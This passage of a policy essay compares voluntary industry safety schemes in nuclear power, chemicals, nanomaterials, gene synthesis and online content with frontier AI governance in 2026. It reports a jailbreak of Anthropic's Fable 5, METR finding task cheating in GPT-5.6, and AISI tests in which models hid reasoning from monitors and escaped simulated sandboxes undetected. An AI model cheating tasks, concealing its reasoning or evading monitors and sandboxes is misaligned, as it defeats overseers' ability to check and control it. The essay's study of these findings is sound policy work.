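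Making a scheme more rewarding doesn't necessarily attract more firms. Governments attach strict entry conditions to the programmes with the best rewards, so few firms apply. Coglianese and Nash call this a "participation paradox". INPO avoids the problem because a utility that stayed outside would have trouble keeping its insurance.

INPO's members agreed on what was dangerous. There was little such agreement in nanotechnology, where many of the methods for measuring the materials did not yet exist. The other schemes fall in between. DNA companies agree about listed pathogens but not about many other sequences. Platforms can easily agree to block copies of the Christchurch attack video, but "glorifying" terrorism is harder to define.

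How much agreement a scheme needs on what to look for depends on how it checks. INPO avoids checklists and relies on experienced inspectors, who can judge a control room without a complete list of faults. Software that compares DNA orders or video files needs an exact list. The lack of an exact list for DNA has also made it hard to test DNA companies fairly, so disagreement about what is dangerous weakens the checks on members too.

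The chemical industry is a counterexample. Experts had toxicity figures for hundreds of substances, which allowed King and Lenox to compare companies. The industry could have used those figures to set targets for the most harmful releases, but its pollution code called only for continuing reductions.

### How quickly each industry acted

In the table below, "alarm" means the event or meeting that first drew wide attention to the problem, and "rule" means the first substantial government requirement on the same subject.

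| Field | Alarm | Voluntary scheme | Government rule | Alarm to scheme | Scheme to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | Regulator's plan for training and control rooms, 1980 | 9 months | About a year at most |
| Chemicals, US | Bhopal, 1984 | Responsible Care, 1988 | Law covers 75% of its activities by 2002 | 4 years | Up to 14 years |
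| Nanomaterials, US | EPA's first public meeting, 2005 | Reporting programme, January 2008 | Reporting rule, August 2017 | Over 2 years | Over 9 years |
| Gene synthesis, US | Synthetic poliovirus, 2002 | IGSC protocol, November 2009 | Condition on federal research grants, April 2025 | 7 years | Over 15 years |
| Terrorist content, EU | No single event | Shared database, December 2016 | One-hour removal rule, June 2022 | – | 5½ years |

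How long an industry took to act depends on which alarm we count from. If we count from the Guardian's smallpox purchase in 2006, the gene synthesis industry took three years to agree on its protocol, not seven. The rules also differ in whom they cover. The American grant condition never applied to private buyers, and it was in doubt within days.

The nuclear industry acted fastest but had the shortest lead over the law, because the accident that prompted it to act also alarmed the regulator. In the other fields, the length of the lead may have depended more on how slowly government acted than on how quickly industry did. France required companies to report nanomaterials years before the United States did, although companies in both countries worked with the same kinds of material.

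Writing a standard is also quicker than checking that anyone follows it. Responsible Care's independent audits began in 2005, 21 years after Bhopal, and by then the law already required most of what its codes contained. The IGSC has had a written protocol since 2009 but still tests its members only when they join. If speed is judged by when working checks on members began, the industries' advantage is much smaller, and the chemical industry has none.

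According to the RSPB, a 2013 review by Britain's environment department found that voluntary environmental schemes tended to have less effect than regulation or taxes and took longer to deliver results. Negotiating the terms can itself be slow. A Danish agreement on packaging waste took two and a half years to negotiate.

### How schemes ended or lost members

Some schemes ran out of people or money. The first gene synthesis consortium depended on volunteers and gradually stopped working. The Responsible Nano Code reached a pilot assessment, but its researchers couldn't find more funding. Both had willing companies and a plausible plan, and a modest compulsory fee, like the one GIFCT now charges, might have kept them going.

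Other schemes gave firms no reason to join. This was the main problem with the nanomaterial reporting schemes and the European Commission's code, which asked research organisations for an open-ended promise and offered little in return. The seal of approval that the smaller gene synthesis association planned had a related weakness, since the companies with most of the world's capacity had set up their own group. EPA's 33/50 programme attracted about 1,300 companies with very easy terms, but the agency's attempt to continue it with stricter entry conditions failed.

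A firm that faces no penalty for leaving may also leave when its priorities change. X left GIFCT in 2025 and lost only its access to the shared tools. In Australia, an association of smaller chemical companies withdrew from Responsible Care, partly because of the cost and partly because members feared having to disclose commercial secrets.

Neither departure ended the scheme, but both reduced its coverage. The effect of a departure depends largely on who leaves. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed without leaders such as Dow and DuPont, whereas outsiders were not greatly troubled that smaller firms were absent. In gene synthesis, a small company's exit could matter much more, because it would give buyers refused by the large providers another place to try.

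None of these schemes ended because somebody caught its members cheating. Most of them had no reliable way to catch anyone.

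## Whether frontier AI meets those conditions

As of December 2026, frontier AI meets two of the seven conditions, partly meets four and fails the one on cost. This assessment applies mainly to the leading American companies, which have made the most detailed promises.

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms, hard to enter | Partly met | A few American companies lead, but Chinese open-weight models are only months behind |
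| One firm's failure harms all | Met | The US government restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic |
| Outsiders can check conduct | Partly met | Testers can examine models but see little of what companies do internally |
| Somebody can punish | Partly met | The US government can, but has published no rules for doing so |
| Credible threat of law | Met | State and EU laws exist, and Congress has three serious bills |
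| Low cost of compliance | Not met | Holding back a model costs sales and can give a rival the lead |
| Agreement on what is dangerous | Partly met | Companies worry about similar dangers but set different thresholds |

### A few leaders, with others close behind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Three companies should find it easier to agree than the 26 utilities that INPO inspected in 2010.

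But the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are only some months behind. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it, run it and try to strip out its safeguards. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. None of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 safety index had published a safety framework.

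As with synthetic DNA, someone planning an attack needs only one supplier that doesn't check. If open-weight models trail by six months, an American agreement to withhold a dangerous ability would only delay its spread by about six months, unless Chinese developers withheld it too. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws.

Chinese developers may be catching up partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. OpenAI had earlier made a similar accusation against DeepSeek.

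Distillation is a standard technique that developers also use to make smaller versions of their own models. Neither accusation shows how much of the Chinese companies' progress depends on copying American models. If much of it does, American companies could widen their lead by preventing the copying. Otherwise, their rivals would probably stay close even without it.

Governments may struggle to control open-weight models. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating them.

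### Whether one company's trouble spreads

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities.

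Other companies did not yet know whether the government was singling out Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) says they found out within two weeks, when news broke that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. OpenAI then released it only to a small group of partners, reportedly because of similar concerns about cybersecurity.

GPT-5.6 had strong cyber abilities, so the government might have restricted it even if Fable had never had a problem. A rival can also gain customers when another company has to withdraw its model. The evidence for shared harm therefore comes from one ambiguous episode, but that is more evidence than the gene synthesis industry has had.

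The Center for AI Safety cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 63 per cent of respondents thought AI was "advancing too quickly". People who think this about AI as a whole may not give the more careful companies much credit after an accident.

### What outsiders can check

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight of an AI model into three stages: auditing it before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Outsiders do best at auditing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

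Outsiders can also examine a model once it is on sale. METR, for example, detected cheating on software tasks more often in GPT-5.6's most powerful version than in any other public model it had tested in the same setting. Testing before release can miss weaknesses. Government, private and company testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Amazon still reportedly found a way around them.

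Outsiders see much less of what happens inside a company, where staff may use a powerful model long before the public can. CSIS reports that Illinois has approved a law requiring outside audits. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but removed them. Six companies promised the White House that they would engage auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could help if they get access to internal systems and not just finished models.

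#### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

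The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64 per cent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of runs there. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

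OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links better unwritten reasoning to improvements in a model's basic training. Later training can increase the model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they improve as developers build more capable systems.

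INPO's inspectors can watch operators at work and ask them to explain a decision, whereas an AI auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning may be reading an incomplete account. The institute still considers monitoring useful, so frontier AI partly meets the condition, but the checks may weaken just as the companies' first auditors start work.

### Who can punish

The June order was a heavier penalty than any consortium has imposed on a member. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's foreign employees. The order was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

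The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that Anthropic had to agree to search for weaknesses in its own security, work with officials on later releases and tell them when people misused its models. The Commerce Department's testers also checked a new safety filter. Peach Bottom's owner likewise became more cooperative once it needed the regulator's permission to restart its reactors.

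But the penalty was not for breaking a promise. Anthropic had said at launch that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It called this jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that argument, but the government did not publish a standard to rebut it.

An executive order in June set up only a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises it for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Companies cannot easily avoid a penalty if they don't know what would trigger it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had still not published the resulting framework, so outsiders did not know which models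 it covered.

California's SB 53 links penalties to promises more closely, although companies can still write vague safety frameworks or weaken them.

The Frontier Model Forum has much less power, because a member that left would lose little that its customers would notice.

Customers often push companies towards fewer precautions. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks had real drawbacks. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Once audits exist, large business customers could instead ask for the results, as car makers did with their chemical suppliers.

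Insurers could have more influence over AI companies if those companies faced larger legal claims. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. Insurers that expected to pay such claims would have a reason to charge careless developers more. To match the nuclear industry's insurer, they would also have to make cover depend on independent inspections, and developers would have to need the cover.

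### How credible the threat of law is

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
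| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress has also been slow with earlier bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

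Trump's position makes a strict law less likely. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to CSIS. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected even to the June restrictions. He argued in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that they departed from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

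Frontier AI companies already face some binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have approved laws, although CSIS found that the states' strictest proposals had failed and that those that passed resembled existing industry practice. The EU's AI Act covers more models and a wider range of harms than any of the state laws.

The threat is credible because a company that ignores safety has reason to expect someone to intervene. Frontier AI is therefore in a much stronger position than the nanomaterial schemes were. But American companies have more reason to fear a sudden order about one model than a comprehensive federal law, and a sudden order gives them less reason to build lasting systems for checking one another.

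### What restraint costs

Checking a DNA customer by hand costs about $14, or 7 to 20 per cent of the price of a typical single order. AI assistance cuts this to less than 2 per cent. Delaying an AI release costs far more in dollars, but proportionally the gap is smaller than one might expect.

Fable was unavailable for 19 days. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If a company's best model earns most of its money in the six months before something better replaces it, a 13-day delay would take up about 7 per cent of that period and a 19-day withdrawal about 10 per cent. The company might lose a smaller share of its revenue if customers used its older models in the meantime.

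However, a DNA company can keep filling other orders while it investigates one customer. An AI company has to hold back the whole product, often without knowing how long a fix will take, and a rival may take the lead in the meantime. Stopping development would hurt a company much more than postponing a release, which helps explain why no company has offered to pause first.

Testing a model and publishing a framework cost less. A short delay may also save a company money overall if it prevents a forced withdrawal later, and companies have had more reason to think so since June. But AI companies have no reward for holding back a model that is ready to sell that is as dependable as the operating time a nuclear utility gains when its reactor runs safely.

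### Where companies draw the line

Eleven of the 12 safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 covered biological or chemical threats, and ten listed cyberattacks. Only six covered AI that automates AI research. METR also gives examples of companies setting different thresholds for the same danger.

| Company | Who the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain, and use, weapons of mass destruction |
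| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, first level | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft, "High" | Experts, or people with moderate skill | Develop new threats (experts) or known ones (moderate skill) |

All four depend on judgements about how much help is too much, and on a baseline to measure that help against. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could argue that a model is below the threshold because a competitor's model does the same thing. If every company reasoned that way, only the first to reach a dangerous ability would have to act.

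The dispute over Fable showed a similar gap. The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic said it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later called for a "shared industry framework" for judging how serious a jailbreak is. AI companies agree on more than nanotechnology companies did, but an auditor could not yet apply one standard to all of them.

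### Antitrust limits

Competing companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission has also questioned the companies' sincerity.

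Much safety work probably doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods or incident reports should carry less legal risk than agreeing when to release a model. But a consortium may need agreements about release timing to stop its members from racing one another.

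### Nuclear operators or nanotechnology companies

The strongest argument for comparing frontier AI with nuclear power is that a few large companies share a reputation, employ most of the relevant experts and answer to a government that can take their products off the market. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the companies' agreement with the White House as a path towards self-regulation, but does not compare it with the nuclear industry's. The signatories' internal teams, outside auditors and board committees could become an inspection system like INPO's, and CAISI could apply outside pressure as the nuclear regulator did at Peach Bottom.

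The nanotechnology comparison rests on how little outsiders know. Nanomaterial companies chose what to report about products that nobody yet had good methods for measuring. AI companies likewise decide much of what to disclose about their internal work, and the methods for monitoring their models are becoming less effective. Companies outside the main agreements can still sell similar products or give them away. Wheeler's objection that the White House accord lets companies set the limits of their own oversight also fits the comparison.

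The nuclear comparison fits better for models that the leading American companies release, because testers can examine them and the government has shown that it can withdraw them. The nanotechnology comparison is closer for models that companies use only internally, because outsiders have far less information about them. Neither industry had anything like open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.
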